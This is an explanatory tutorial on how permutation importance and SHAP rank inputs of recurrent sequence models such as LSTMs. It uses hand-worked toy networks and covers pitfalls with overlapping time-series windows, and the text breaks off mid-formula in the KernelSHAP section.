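# Permutation importance and SHAP for neural sequence models: what each measures and when they disagree

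## What a recurrent network does with its inputs, and what influence can mean

Permutation importance and SHAP are methods for ranking the inputs of a trained prediction model by how much they matter. Permutation importance shuffles one input across the examples in a dataset and measures how much the model's average error rises. SHAP divides each prediction among the inputs, and averaging the size of each input's share over many predictions gives a ranking. Neither method requires access to the model's internals, so both work on almost any kind of model, and analysts often report them side by side. The two rankings sometimes disagree, and the disagreements are harder to explain in models that process sequences, such as weather records or a customer's payments, because each input is a whole history rather than a single number.

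SHAP is based on a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used this rule to unify several existing explanation methods and named the result SHAP. Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2019) gave a version for any prediction model.

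### How a recurrent network reads a window

A tutorial by Attri, Sharma and colleagues (2020), *Timeseries forecasting for weather prediction*, shows how the data usually look. A weather station in Jena, Germany, logs temperature, pressure, humidity and other quantities every ten minutes. The tutorial keeps seven of them, takes one reading an hour for five days, and trains a network to predict the temperature twelve hours later. The data enter the network in blocks of shape 256 × 120 × 7, meaning 256 windows of 120 time steps, with seven features at each step. A window is the run of consecutive steps used for one prediction. A feature is one measured variable over the whole window, and a cell is one feature at one step, so each Jena window has 840 cells. The order of the axes is a convention, but it is easy to get wrong. The *LSTM* module in PyTorch, a popular neural network library, expects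 time steps on the first axis by default, so anyone who shuffles that axis thinking it holds the windows will shuffle the time steps instead.

A recurrent network goes through the window one step at a time. It carries along a list of numbers, the hidden state, and at each step it mixes that list with the new readings:

h(t) = σ(W_h h(t−1) + W_x x(t))

Here x(t) holds the features at step t, W_h and W_x are tables of trained weights that stay the same at every step, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that usually keeps the result within a fixed range. The hidden state normally starts at zero, and after the last step an output layer turns the final hidden state into the prediction. In the Jena network the hidden state has 32 entries, so the 840 cells can affect the prediction only through those 32 numbers. *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes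 this as compression into a fixed-size state, with the risk that the network discards information that is needed later.

An early reading can therefore affect the prediction only through every later hidden state. An analyst who perturbs the latest readings and leaves the hidden state unchanged will miss all of that influence. For this reason, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) adapted SHAP to sequences in *TimeSHAP* and tested it on a recurrent model that detects bank account takeovers. In the cases the model flagged, the most recent event contributed on average only 41% of the score.

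In the plain recurrence above, old information passes through the same weights and the same curve at every step, and it tends to fade quickly. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second list called the cell state (no relation to the cells of a window) and controls it with gates:

c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t)

h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and g(t) is the new content that can be added to the cell state. The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network recomputes at each step from the current readings and the previous hidden state. Over twenty steps, a forget gate that stays at 0.9 preserves about 12% of the cell state's original content, while one that stays at 0.5 preserves about a millionth.

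Because the readings set the gates, and the gates multiply the stored state, the effect of one reading depends on the others. For example, a jump in wind speed could push a forget gate towards zero and erase a day of temperature history. Inputs that multiply each other have no separate effects to compare, so any ranking requires some way of dividing the credit among them.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) merges the LSTM's forget and input gates into a single update gate and has no separate cell state. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), it has roughly 25% fewer parameters than an LSTM of the same hidden size and performs about as well on many sequence tasks. Recurrent layers are also used in production language models. *M²RNN* (2026) describes a common arrangement in these models that puts one attention layer, which compares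 positions in the sequence directly, after every seven recurrent layers.

### Three things "which input matters?" can ask

An input's influence can mean three things. SHAP measures how much the input moves the model's prediction, and permutation importance measures how much it lowers the model's error. The usual way to measure how much the task requires the input's information is to retrain the model without it and see how much worse the model gets, a method called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO).

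Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that SHAP rankings depend only on the prediction function, not on the true outcomes, so they can be computed on data without outcomes. A permutation score requires outcomes because it is a difference between two errors. Both methods describe a single fixed model. Retraining produces a second model, and Fisher and colleagues argue that comparing the two does not measure how much either model relies on the input. They call what it measures "algorithm reliance" because the two models share a training algorithm.

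A toy model from the proofs of Ewald and colleagues illustrates the separation. The target is pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the feature x1 has the same mean and variance but is independent of the target. The model predicts x1. Its prediction changes one for one with x1, so SHAP attributes the whole prediction to x1. The mean squared error is 2, and it stays at 2 after shuffling because x1 was already unrelated to the target, so the permutation score is zero. A model retrained without x1 would have a lower error of 1.

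If we add x2, an exact copy of x1, and the model predicts x1 − x2, its prediction on real data is always zero. This is the best available guess, and the error is 1. Shuffling x1 breaks the match between the two copies and raises the error to 3. The permutation score of x1 is therefore 2, although x1 carries no information about the target and retraining without it would not increase the error. Ordinary training can produce such a model. When Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model with interactions to simulated data, the fit contained the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2 for two near-identical features that were independent of the target, and permutation importance marked both as relevant.

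So "what lowers the error" has to mean what lowers this particular model's error when its inputs no longer fit together. "What moves the prediction" depends on what replaces the inputs that are taken away. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare replacements that ignore the remaining inputs with replacements that are consistent with them. They conclude that the right choice depends on whether the analyst wants to know what the model does or to learn about the world behind the data.

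Some researchers deliberately report both measures. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) uses permutation importance to measure how much a feature contributes to accuracy on new data. It uses SHAP to measure the size of the feature's effect on the prediction and its direction, which a permutation score cannot show.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) make the same argument more generally in *Null importance*. They define several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant, prove when these coincide, and advise against swapping methods or benchmarking them against each other unless they target the same sense. In the causal sense, a feature is irrelevant if intervening on it would not change the outcome. Neither permutation importance nor SHAP in its usual form shows whether this is the case. For example, if heating affects comfort only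 through room temperature, a model given the room temperature can ignore the heating, even though turning the heating off would change comfort.

### Correlation and redundancy

Two temperature sensors a few metres apart on the same roof are correlated, because their readings rise and fall together. If the target is tomorrow's electricity demand, they are also redundant, because they carry much of the same information about the target and the second reading adds almost nothing to the first.

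Correlation and interchangeability often go together, but either can occur without the other. If one sensor is moved inside an unheated building and the target is the heat that flows through the wall, the two sensors' readings still correlate strongly over the year. But the flow depends on the difference between the readings, so neither sensor can replace the other. Raskutti and colleagues take a feature spread evenly between −1 and 1, add its square as a second feature, and make the target equal to the square. The correlation between the features is zero, although either one determines the target completely. Attri and colleagues used a table of correlations to judge relative and specific humidity redundant, and dropped relative humidity. That is a reasonable shortcut, but it would miss the redundancy between the feature and its square, and it would wrongly drop one of the sensors on either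 side of the wall.

In the example with the square, a linear model loses accuracy when it is retrained without the second feature, because it cannot compute a square, while a flexible model loses nothing. The information "the task needs" therefore depends on the kind of model one retrains.

Differences between methods are also clearest when inputs are redundant. Raskutti and colleagues simulated pairs of near-copies in which both inputs entered the formula for the target. Permutation importance gave the copies high scores, but LOCO gave them low scores because the model retrained without one copy could use the other. Two equally accurate models with almost identical predictions can also produce quite different rankings if, for example, one uses only the first roof sensor and the other uses the average of both.

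A feature can correlate with its own past as well as with other features. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. For example, the temperature at two o'clock is close to the temperature at one o'clock, and Attri and colleagues keep only every sixth reading because they expect no drastic change within an hour. Correlation between features makes it harder to rank the features, while autocorrelation mainly makes it harder to rank the time steps, because the neighbours of a removed reading still carry most of its information. A single reading can therefore seem unimportant even when the model needs the feature's history as a whole.

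### A recurrent network small enough to solve by hand

To see where two rankings part, it helps to have a network whose workings are fully known. The one used from here on has two features and a hidden state with a single entry:

h(t) = a h(t−1) + w1 x1(t) + w2 x2(t)

The state starts at h(0) = 0, and the prediction is the final state, h(T). The number a sets how much of the old state is kept at each step, and w1 and w2 are the weights of the two features. The network has no gates and no nonlinear activation function.

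Set a = 0.5, take a window of three steps, and substitute each line into the next:

h(1) = w1 x1(1) + w2 x2(1)

h(2) = 0.5 h(1) + w1 x1(2) + w2 x2(2)

h(3) = 0.5 h(2) + w1 x1(3) + w2 x2(3)

The last reading enters the prediction at full strength, the one before it passes through one halving, and the first passes through two. The lag weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Collecting the terms of each feature gives

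h(3) = w1 S1 + w2 S2

where S1 = x1(3) + 0.5 x1(2) + 0.25 x1(1), and S2 is the same sum for x2. These sums are the weighted histories of the two features. Suppose x1 reads 4, 2, 1 over the three steps, x2 reads 0, 2, 3, and the weights are w1 = 2 and w2 = 1. Then S1 = 3, S2 = 4 and the prediction is 10. Stepping through the recurrence gives 8, then 10, then 10 again. Each of the three x1 readings adds exactly 1 to S1: the oldest is four times as large as the newest and counts for a quarter as much.

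Writing out the steps like this is called unrolling. It works for any recurrent network, but only a linear one reduces to sums with fixed weights. *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes efficient modern layers that keep the recurrence linear in the hidden state but let the inputs control the coefficients. In those layers, as in an LSTM, the lag weights change from window to window. The small model deliberately omits this input control. Its features never multiply each other, so interactions cannot explain a disagreement between two methods about it.

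Two features with equal weights and equally variable readings can still affect the prediction by different amounts. Suppose both have weight 1 and readings of variance 1, but x1 varies independently from step to step while x2 holds one value throughout each window. The variance of S1 is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625, or about 1.31. S2 is 1.75 times a single reading, so its variance is about 3.06. x2 therefore moves the prediction about 50% more than x1, only because its readings add up instead of partly cancelling. Later comparisons of whole histories therefore use each S rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with its weight multiplied by its original standard deviation, which changes the prediction only by a constant. In this example, the rescaled weights are about 1.15 for x1 and 1.75 for x2.

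## How to compute permutation importance for a recurrent network

A feature's permutation score is the difference between two average losses of the same trained model. One is the model's ordinary loss. For the other, each example keeps its target and its other features but receives the feature of interest from an unrelated example. If a and b are two independent examples, x1 is the feature, x2 stands for all the other features and L is the loss, then

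e_orig = average of L(yᵇ, f(x1ᵇ, x2ᵇ))

e_switch = average of L(yᵇ, f(x1ᵃ, x2ᵇ))

permutation score = e_switch − e_orig

The borrowed values are realistic for x1 alone, but they carry no information about the target yᵇ. Fisher and colleagues, who proposed this definition, mostly use the ratio e_switch / e_orig. A ratio of 1 means scrambling the feature leaves the loss unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the loss. Within one model, the two forms rank the features identically because e_orig is the same for every feature. The ratio has no units, which helps when comparing targets, but it becomes very large for an almost perfect model.

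For a recurrent network, an example is a window and x1 is a whole history.

### Four windows worked by hand

The small linear network from the previous section, with a = 0.5, w1 = 2 and w2 = 1, predicts 2·S1 + S2, where S1 and S2 are the weighted histories of its two features. Suppose the test set has four windows:

| Window | x1 readings, oldest first | S1 | S2 | Prediction | Target | Squared error |
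|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| B | 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 0, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The ordinary loss is 1. Now give window A the x1 history of window D. The prediction drops to 2·0 + 4 = 4, the target is still 11, and the squared error is 49. Doing this for every combination gives the following losses, with the receiving window on the left and the donor of the x1 history along the top:

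| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 25 | 9 | 49 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| D | 25 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The main estimator of Fisher and colleagues averages over all pairs of different windows, here the twelve off-diagonal entries. For x1, these entries average 13, so the permutation score is 12. The same calculation for x2 gives a switched loss of 5 and a score of 4.

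The average must exclude the diagonal because the definition requires two independent examples, and a window is not independent of itself. The diagonal entries are ordinary losses, so including them would lower the average to 10 and the score to 9. In general, including them multiplies the score by (n − 1)/n for n windows, which reduces it by a quarter with four windows and by almost nothing with 3,000.

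Scoring all pairs of 3,000 windows would take about nine million predictions per feature. Breiman's original method uses one random shuffle and needs only 3,000 predictions. A shuffle uses one entry from each row and each column of the table. Exchanging A with D and B with C gives an average loss of 19 and a score of 18, while exchanging A with C and B with D gives a score of 6. A fully random shuffle leaves, on average, one window with its own history, so its expected score is 9, the same as the all-pairs score with the diagonal included.

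Fisher and colleagues propose an alternative that takes little computation and doesn't have this bias. They split the dataset in half and swap the feature between corresponding windows in the two halves. With the four windows, A swaps with C and B with D. The estimate is correct on average, but here it is 6 rather than 12, because with so few windows the result of a single exchange depends mostly on chance.

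### The procedure

scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, the guide to a widely used Python implementation, outlines the algorithm for tables with one column per feature. For windows, the steps are:

1. Fix the trained model. Turn off dropout and any other randomness, and start the hidden state from zero in every window, so that no unshuffled history leaks in from the window before.
2. Take held-out windows and store their targets separately from their inputs.
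3. Choose the loss, and compute it on the intact windows.
4. Exchange one feature's histories between windows. Shuffle along the axis that holds the windows, keep the steps of each history in order, and leave everything else alone.
5. Compute the loss again and subtract the ordinary loss.
6. Repeat with other shuffles, then move on to the next feature and use the same set of shuffles for it.
7. Report the mean score of each feature and its spread.

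The model has to predict reasonably well before you compute permutation importance. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a feature with a low score in a bad model could be very important in a good one.

The choice of loss can change which features appear in the result. In scikit-learn's example, a linear model predicts diabetes progression, and the guide lists only the features whose mean importance over 30 shuffles is more than two standard deviations above zero. The patient's sex is listed when the loss is squared error but not when it is percentage error. The other three listed features stay in the same order. A sensible default is the loss that users will judge the model by.

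The spread of scores over repeated shuffles reflects only the randomness of the shuffling, and other sources of variation can be much larger. In *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, Feik, Lerch and Stühmer (2024) computed each score on ten training runs of the same network and reported the spread across those runs, which is the relevant figure for anyone who plans to retrain.

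The ranking can also depend on which test windows are used. In *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, Choi, Park and Cho (2026) ranked the inputs of several non-recurrent forecasters by permutation and checked whether the rankings repeated. For TimesNet on electricity data, the rankings from two halves of the shuffles had a correlation of 0.93, and those from two random halves of the test windows had a correlation of 0.94. Across four consecutive stretches of the test period, the correlation was only 0.03. Repeating the shuffle would not have shown that the ranking depended on the dates. The problem does not always occur, since TimesNet's correlation across the four stretches was 0.95 on solar power data, but comparing rankings across stretches takes almost no extra work.

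### What to shuffle

A feature in a recurrent network's input window can be shuffled in several ways because it has a value at each time step, whereas a feature in a table has only one value per row. Each way of shuffling measures something different.

Exchanging a feature's whole history tests how much the model relies on that feature overall, so the whole history is the right unit to shuffle when ranking features. The method also works for groups of features. In *Transformers vs. Recurrent Models for Estimating Forest Gross Primary Production*, Montero, Mahecha and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM and a transformer to estimate how much carbon dioxide European forests take up each day. They used 28 features, including 18 that summarised optical satellite images, and shuffled them in four groups by type of measurement. Both networks relied most on solar radiation, then on the optical group,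 then on surface temperature, and hardly at all on radar.

Shuffling a single time step, or a band of neighbouring steps, tests which parts of the window the model uses. In *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, Csaky (2023) shuffled 100-millisecond bands of brain recordings, alone and in combination with small groups of neighbouring sensors, to find which times and sensor locations a classifier used to identify the image a person was looking at.

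Scores for single steps do not add up to the score of the whole history. An earlier version of a paper by Sood and Craven (2021) contains a formula that shows why. It assumes squared error, features that are independent of each other, and a model that adds up separate contributions, as the small linear network does. If g_W is what a band contributes to the prediction and g_rest is what the rest of the same feature contributes, the expected score of the band is

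2·[cov(y, g_W) − cov(g_W, g_rest)]

When the model is correct apart from random noise, cov(y, g_W) equals var(g_W) + cov(g_W, g_rest), and the score reduces to 2·var(g_W).

The previous section ended by comparing two features, one that varies from step to step and one that is steady within each window. Shuffling one step at a time gives both features scores of 2, 0.5 and 0.125, which add up to about 2.6. Shuffling the whole history gives 2.6 for the varying feature but 6.1 for the steady one. Adding up the single-step scores would therefore make the features look equally important, and would miss more than half of the model's reliance on the steady one.

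*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) cites a comparison of permutation importance with integrated gradients, a method that uses the model's internal derivatives, on recurrent networks for financial data. The comparison found that permutation importance was better at showing which variable mattered and integrated gradients was better at showing when it mattered.

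In datasets with many stations, patients or customers, another choice is whether the donor window can come from a different one. If every donor window comes from the same customer as the window it alters, the score leaves out what the feature reveals about differences between customers. Feik and colleagues, whose network corrects temperature forecasts at 122 weather stations, shuffled each feature across days and then across stations and forecast runs within the day. This mixes the stations, but each station's identifier still appears equally often every day.

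### Finding the relevant steps, and testing their order

*Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (Sood and Craven, 2022) combines several of these shuffles in a method called TIME. TIME first swaps a feature's whole history between windows. If the loss rises significantly, it looks for the stretch of steps responsible, then tests whether the order of the readings within that stretch matters.

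To find the stretch, TIME trims the history from both ends. It first shuffles the older half of the steps and compares the score with a small fraction of the whole-history score. If the score is below that fraction, the model hardly uses those steps, and TIME tries a longer piece. Otherwise, it tries a shorter one. This binary search needs only a few trials even for a long window. TIME then repeats the search from the recent end, and the steps left in the middle are the relevant stretch. The fraction is (1 − γ)/2, where the analyst sets γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, each trimmed end must score less than 5% of the whole-history score. For the varying feature above, the oldest of the three steps scores 0.125 out of 2.625, or 4.8%, so TIME would trim it. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.5% and the step would stay.

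The order test rearranges the steps inside each window without using values from other windows. Reversing the x1 history of window A from 4, 2, 1 to 1, 2, 4 raises S1 from 3 to 5.25 and the prediction from 10 to 14.5, because the network gives recent readings more weight. A network with a = 1 would weight all steps equally, so its prediction would not change. Reordering a feature that is constant within a window would not change any network's prediction, however unequally the network weights the steps.

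Sood and Craven test the effect of order both across the whole history and within the relevant window, and the two results can differ. Suppose a model takes a plain average of the last ten of fifty readings. Reordering all fifty would move older readings into the last ten and raise the loss, even though the order within those ten doesn't affect the model's output. Only the test within the window can show this, but in simulations it missed more of the real order effects. *OrdShap* (2025) addresses a similar question, using Shapley values to separate the effect of a feature's value from that of its position in the sequence.

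For each test, TIME computes a p-value by counting the shuffles whose loss is no higher than the ordinary loss, adding one, and dividing by the number of shuffles plus one. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.02. Because there are many tests, TIME also applies a correction that limits the expected share of findings that are false. Sood and Craven set this limit at 10%.

Sood and Craven tested TIME on 100 simulated datasets with ten features over 20 steps, where five of the features were relevant. TIME found 93% of the relevant features, and about 4% of the features it reported were irrelevant. Shuffling each cell separately found 84%, and 16% of the features it reported were irrelevant, even though Sood and Craven set the number of features to report. Without that number, and with a similar correction for false findings, it found only 33%, probably because each cell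 has a small effect and there are 200 cells to test. The simulations favour TIME in one respect, because every relevant feature had exactly one contiguous stretch of relevant steps, as TIME assumes.

The results were closer on a real LSTM, which predicts deaths in intensive care from 76 features over 48 hours. TIME marked 31 of the features as important, nearly always in the most recent hours. Sood and Craven retrained the network on only the marked stretches and measured how well it separated patients who died from those who survived, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.835, compared with 0.838 for the original network and 0.801 for random selections of the same size. Selecting the best single cells worked about as well, at 0.837, but those cells lay in 225 separate stretches, so TIME gave a shorter explanation.

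TIME needs windows of equal length with regularly spaced, aligned steps. If a model uses two separate stretches of a window, TIME reports one long stretch that covers both.

### Measuring how far back a network looks

Permutation importance can test a network's memory if you shuffle all features at every step older than some lag. Montero and colleagues did this with their two networks, which both read 120-day windows. For every possible lag, they kept the most recent days intact and swapped everything older between samples.

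Both networks' errors stayed roughly level until only a short recent stretch was intact, and then the LSTM's error rose more sharply. The LSTM had its lowest error with about 49 intact days, and the transformer with about 119. Montero and colleagues conclude that the LSTM works well with much shorter sequences. The general pattern is plausible for a network that compresses its past into a fixed-size state, but the exact day counts are less reliable because small random differences determine where the lowest point falls on a nearly level curve.

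During periods of unusually low carbon uptake, such as droughts, the LSTM's median error fell from 0.370 with all inputs intact to 0.289 with everything older than about four days scrambled. This drop in error means the permutation score is negative. Some of the drop will come from choosing the best of 120 lags after seeing the results.

This kind of test measures how much memory the model uses, which can be more than the task requires. In the small network, scrambling the two older steps of the steady feature raises the loss by 2·0.75², or about 1.1. But the newest reading contains all the information in the older two, so a network retrained on that reading alone would predict just as well.

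### Overlapping windows and other traps

When windows of 120 hourly readings start an hour apart, consecutive windows share 119 readings, and a single reading can appear in 120 windows. The score therefore depends on whether the analyst shuffles before or after cutting the series into windows. Shuffling whole windows keeps each history intact but pairs it with the wrong target. Shuffling the raw series first fills every window with readings from unrelated hours. As García-García and colleagues point out, simple permutation of a time series destroys its autocorrelation, so the score mixes the loss of information about the target with the effect of giving the model histories that could never occur. For the steady feature in the small network, shuffling windows gives a score of 6.1 and shuffling the raw series gives 4.4. The second score is lower because the shuffled readings partly cancel in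 the weighted sum, so the predictions change less.

Shuffling the raw series is even worse when the feature is also the target, as temperature is in the Jena weather data. If the program takes the targets from the same column after the shuffle, they are scrambled along with the inputs.

When working on the raw series, it is safer to slide the whole column forward or back in time and move the part that runs off one end to the other. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes time-shifting as a special case of permutation testing that preserves dependence over time. The length of the shift matters because moving hourly temperatures by exactly 24 hours, for example, gives each window a history from the same time of day, so the score leaves out most of what the model learns from the daily cycle.

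Neighbouring windows also violate the definition's independence assumption. Among 1,000 windows of 120 steps that start one step apart, a randomly chosen donor overlaps with the receiving window about 22% of the time. Such a donor is nearly a copy, so it pulls the score towards zero, as the diagonal did in the table above. Choi and colleagues avoid this by circularly shifting the list of test windows by at least an eighth of its length, using the same 16 shifts for every feature. The split-halves estimator has a similar benefit if the windows are in time order, because each donor is then half the test set away.

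Overlap also makes a test set look larger than it is. Those 1,000 windows cover 1,119 hours, which is only enough for nine non-overlapping windows. A standard error that treats them as 1,000 independent examples will be far too small, and p-values need the same caution. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* cites a proof that one permutation test for time series is valid in large samples, provided the series behaves the same way throughout and its distant past and future are nearly independent. Many real series have trends and seasons, so they do not meet those conditions. Comparing the scores from separate stretches of the test period is a simple safeguard.

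When the inputs include the target's own past, its importance score is often far larger than the others. Choi and colleagues tested a transformer that forecasts the electricity use of hundreds of customers. Scrambling the customer's own history raised the error at the end of the forecast by 432%. Scrambling all the other customers' histories together, using the same donor window for all of them, raised it by 53%, while scrambling one other customer's history raised it by 0.03% on average. The model could still use the target's recent past when the other inputs were scrambled, so their low individual scores don't mean they are useless, and the 53% increase shows that they matter as a group. It helps to list the target's own history separately and to add a score for all the other features as a group.

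A high score on training windows can mean that the model used the feature to memorise the examples, whereas a high score on held-out windows means that the feature helps with new data. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a feature that matters on the training set but not on the held-out set may be causing the model to overfit. Fisher and colleagues prove that scores from the training data can still be accurate if the class of models is simple enough for the amount of data, but few large recurrent networks will meet that condition. If the windows overlap, a random split does not keep the two sets apart, because almost every held-out window would share most of its readings with some training window. The held-out windows should come from a later period that starts at least one window's length after the training data ends.

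## How to compute SHAP values for a recurrent network

SHAP treats each prediction as the payoff of a game whose players are the inputs. A coalition S is a set of players that keep their true values, and v(S) is the model's prediction when background values replace everything outside S. With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

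where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when i joins S. The first is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that player i makes, with every order counted equally.

### A game with two players

Suppose an LSTM predicts 10 from the true temperature and wind histories. It predicts 6 when background values replace the wind history, 3 when they replace the temperature history, and 2 when they replace both.

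If we add temperature first, it raises the prediction from 2 to 6, and wind then raises it from 6 to 10, so each contributes 4. If we add wind first, it contributes 1 and temperature contributes 7. Averaging the two orders gives 5.5 for temperature and 2.5 for wind. These must sum to 8, the prediction minus the background prediction, because the contributions in each order sum to 8.

This sum rule is the most useful guarantee of Shapley values. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz et al., 2025) lists it with three others, and only the Shapley formula satisfies all four. Of the other three, the first is that players with identical effects get equal values, the second is that a player that never changes the payoff gets zero, and the third is that the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game. The last property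 helps when averaging forecasts from several training runs, because the SHAP values of the average forecast are the averages of the runs' SHAP values.

The Shapley guarantees apply to the game, which is defined by the model and the background data. If two sensors give identical readings but the network gives one of them zero weight, replacing that sensor's readings never changes the prediction, so its SHAP value is zero.

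### The small linear network again

In the linear network from the previous sections, the prediction is w1·S1 + w2·S2, where S1 and S2 are weighted histories. If we replace the x1 history with one from a background window, the prediction changes by w1 times the difference between the two weighted sums. The features never multiply each other, so this change is the same whether x2 has already joined or not. Averaging over the background windows gives x1 a SHAP value of

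w1 (S1 − mean S1)

In *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022) prove that each past value in a linear autoregressive model has a SHAP value equal to its coefficient times the difference between the true value and its replacement.

With w1 = 2, w2 = 1 and the four windows from the permutation example as their own background, the mean of S1 is 1.5, the mean of S2 is 2.5 and the mean prediction is 5.5:

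| Window | Prediction | SHAP of x1 | SHAP of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 3 | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| C | 6 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 3 | −3 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

The SHAP values for each window sum to its prediction minus 5.5. Window D's x1 history is all zeros, but x1 still gets a SHAP value of −3 because zeros are low compared with the other windows.

### Choosing the players

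The players can be whole features, time steps with all their features, longer segments of the window, or single values of one feature at one time step. *Investigating the contribution of image time series observations to cauliflower harvest-readiness prediction*, for example, treats each image in a series as one player to find out which dates affect the prediction.

The size of the calculation depends on whether SHAP values are assigned to features, time steps, or cells, where a cell is one feature at one time step. For a window of the Jena weather data, there are 128 coalitions of the 7 features, about 10^36 of the 120 steps, and about 10^253 of the 840 cells.

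Whether the players are individual cells or whole features also changes the totals. Suppose a feature has weight 1 and lag weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and its readings are independent and standard normal. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is about 0.80, so if the cells are the players, their mean absolute SHAP values are 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20, which add up to 1.40. If the whole feature is one player, its SHAP value is the weighted sum of its readings, which has a standard deviation of 1.15 and a mean absolute value of 0.91. This total is smaller because the readings have mixed signs in three windows out of four, so their contributions partly cancel, whereas taking absolute values cell by cell removes the cancellation.

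For a feature that holds one value throughout each window, no contributions cancel, so both calculations give 1.40. The two features therefore tie if we add up cells, but the steady feature scores about 50% higher if we treat each history as one player. Shuffling single steps produced the same false tie in the permutation scores.

In a linear network, adding up a feature's signed cell values within each window before taking the absolute value gives the value of the whole feature. In a network with interactions, the sum can differ from that value, because splitting a feature into more cells can increase its credit. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two readings of feature A and one reading of feature B are all intact, and 0 otherwise. If the three cells are the players, each gets 1/3 and A's total is 2/3, whereas if the two features are the players, each gets 1/2.

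Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped players, avoid this. They divide the payoff among the groups and then divide each group's share among its members, so B gets 1/2 and A's two readings get 1/4 each. Hertel and colleagues use them to give the past electricity load one share and then split that share among seven days. For ranking features, though, it is simpler to treat each feature's whole history as one player.

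### Choosing the background

Zeros are the easiest background to program, but their meaning depends on the units. Suppose x2 in the small network is a temperature that holds steady within each window. If the analyst switches from Celsius to kelvin and adjusts the output by a constant to keep every prediction the same, x2's SHAP value against zeros still rises by about 478 in every window. The usual standardisation avoids this problem because it makes zero the feature's mean.

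Replacing a removed feature with its mean makes it constant over time. That is tolerable for pressure but not for the hour of the day. Hertel and colleagues point out that a constant hour would mean 168 consecutive hours of midnight. They also note that if the background is an ordinary working day, the holiday feature gets a SHAP value of zero on every working day.

The third option is to fill removed features with real histories from other windows and average the predictions. In a linear network, this gives the same SHAP values as a background of means, but in a nonlinear one even the sign can differ. Suppose the output is the square of a hidden state that has mean 0 and variance 1 across windows. If the background of means sets this state to 0, its prediction is 0, while the average prediction over sampled windows is 1. For a window whose hidden state is 0.5, the prediction is 0.25, so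 the SHAP values add up to +0.25 against the means and −0.75 against the samples. Sampled windows are the better default for explaining why a prediction differs from the model's typical prediction.

The sampling should copy each feature's whole history. Hertel and colleagues explain that if it draws the value at each time step separately, Monday midnight can be followed by Friday noon. Copying whole histories prevents such jumps within a feature, but it can still pair winter dates with 30 °C. Conditional removal addresses this problem by drawing only values that fit the remaining inputs.

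According to the documentation of the SHAP Python library, 100 background samples give a good estimate of the average prediction and 1,000 give a very good one. The samples have to come from different periods. The library's example for recurrent networks, *Keras LSTM for IMDB Sentiment Classification*, uses the first 100 training examples, which are separate film reviews. In the Jena data, however, the first 100 windows overlap and start an hour apart, so they would cover only nine days.

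A simple check is to repeat the explanation with a newly sampled background. In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) did this ten times for one window from each of four datasets. The explanations changed most when the players were single cells.

### Choosing an estimator

With few players, you only need to estimate the background average. Evaluating all 128 coalitions of the seven Jena features with 100 background windows each takes 12,800 predictions, which a small network can make in a few large batches.

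With more players, the program can sample random joining orders. For each order, it starts from the background, restores one player at a time and records the change in the prediction. It then does the same in reverse order. If players interact only in pairs, averaging the changes over one order and its reverse gives the exact SHAP values, because each player in a pair joins second once and the interaction is split evenly between them. Interactions among three or more players need more orders.

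The number of model calls grows with the number of players. Hertel and colleagues forecast a week of German electricity load from 2,184 input cells. If each cell is a player, explaining one forecast with ten orders, each run in both directions with 100 background draws per step, would take 2,184 × 10 × 2 × 100 = 4,368,000 model calls. Treating each outside variable as one player and splitting the past load into seven days leaves 13 players and 26,000 calls. On their hardware, this grouping cut the time per explanation from about eight minutes to 3.5 seconds.

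KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP itself, turns the problem into a regression. It makes predictions for many coalitions and fits a formula that starts from the background prediction and adds a fixed amount for each intact player. With m players, a coalition of size k has the weight

(m − 1) / [ C(m, k) · k · (m − k) ]

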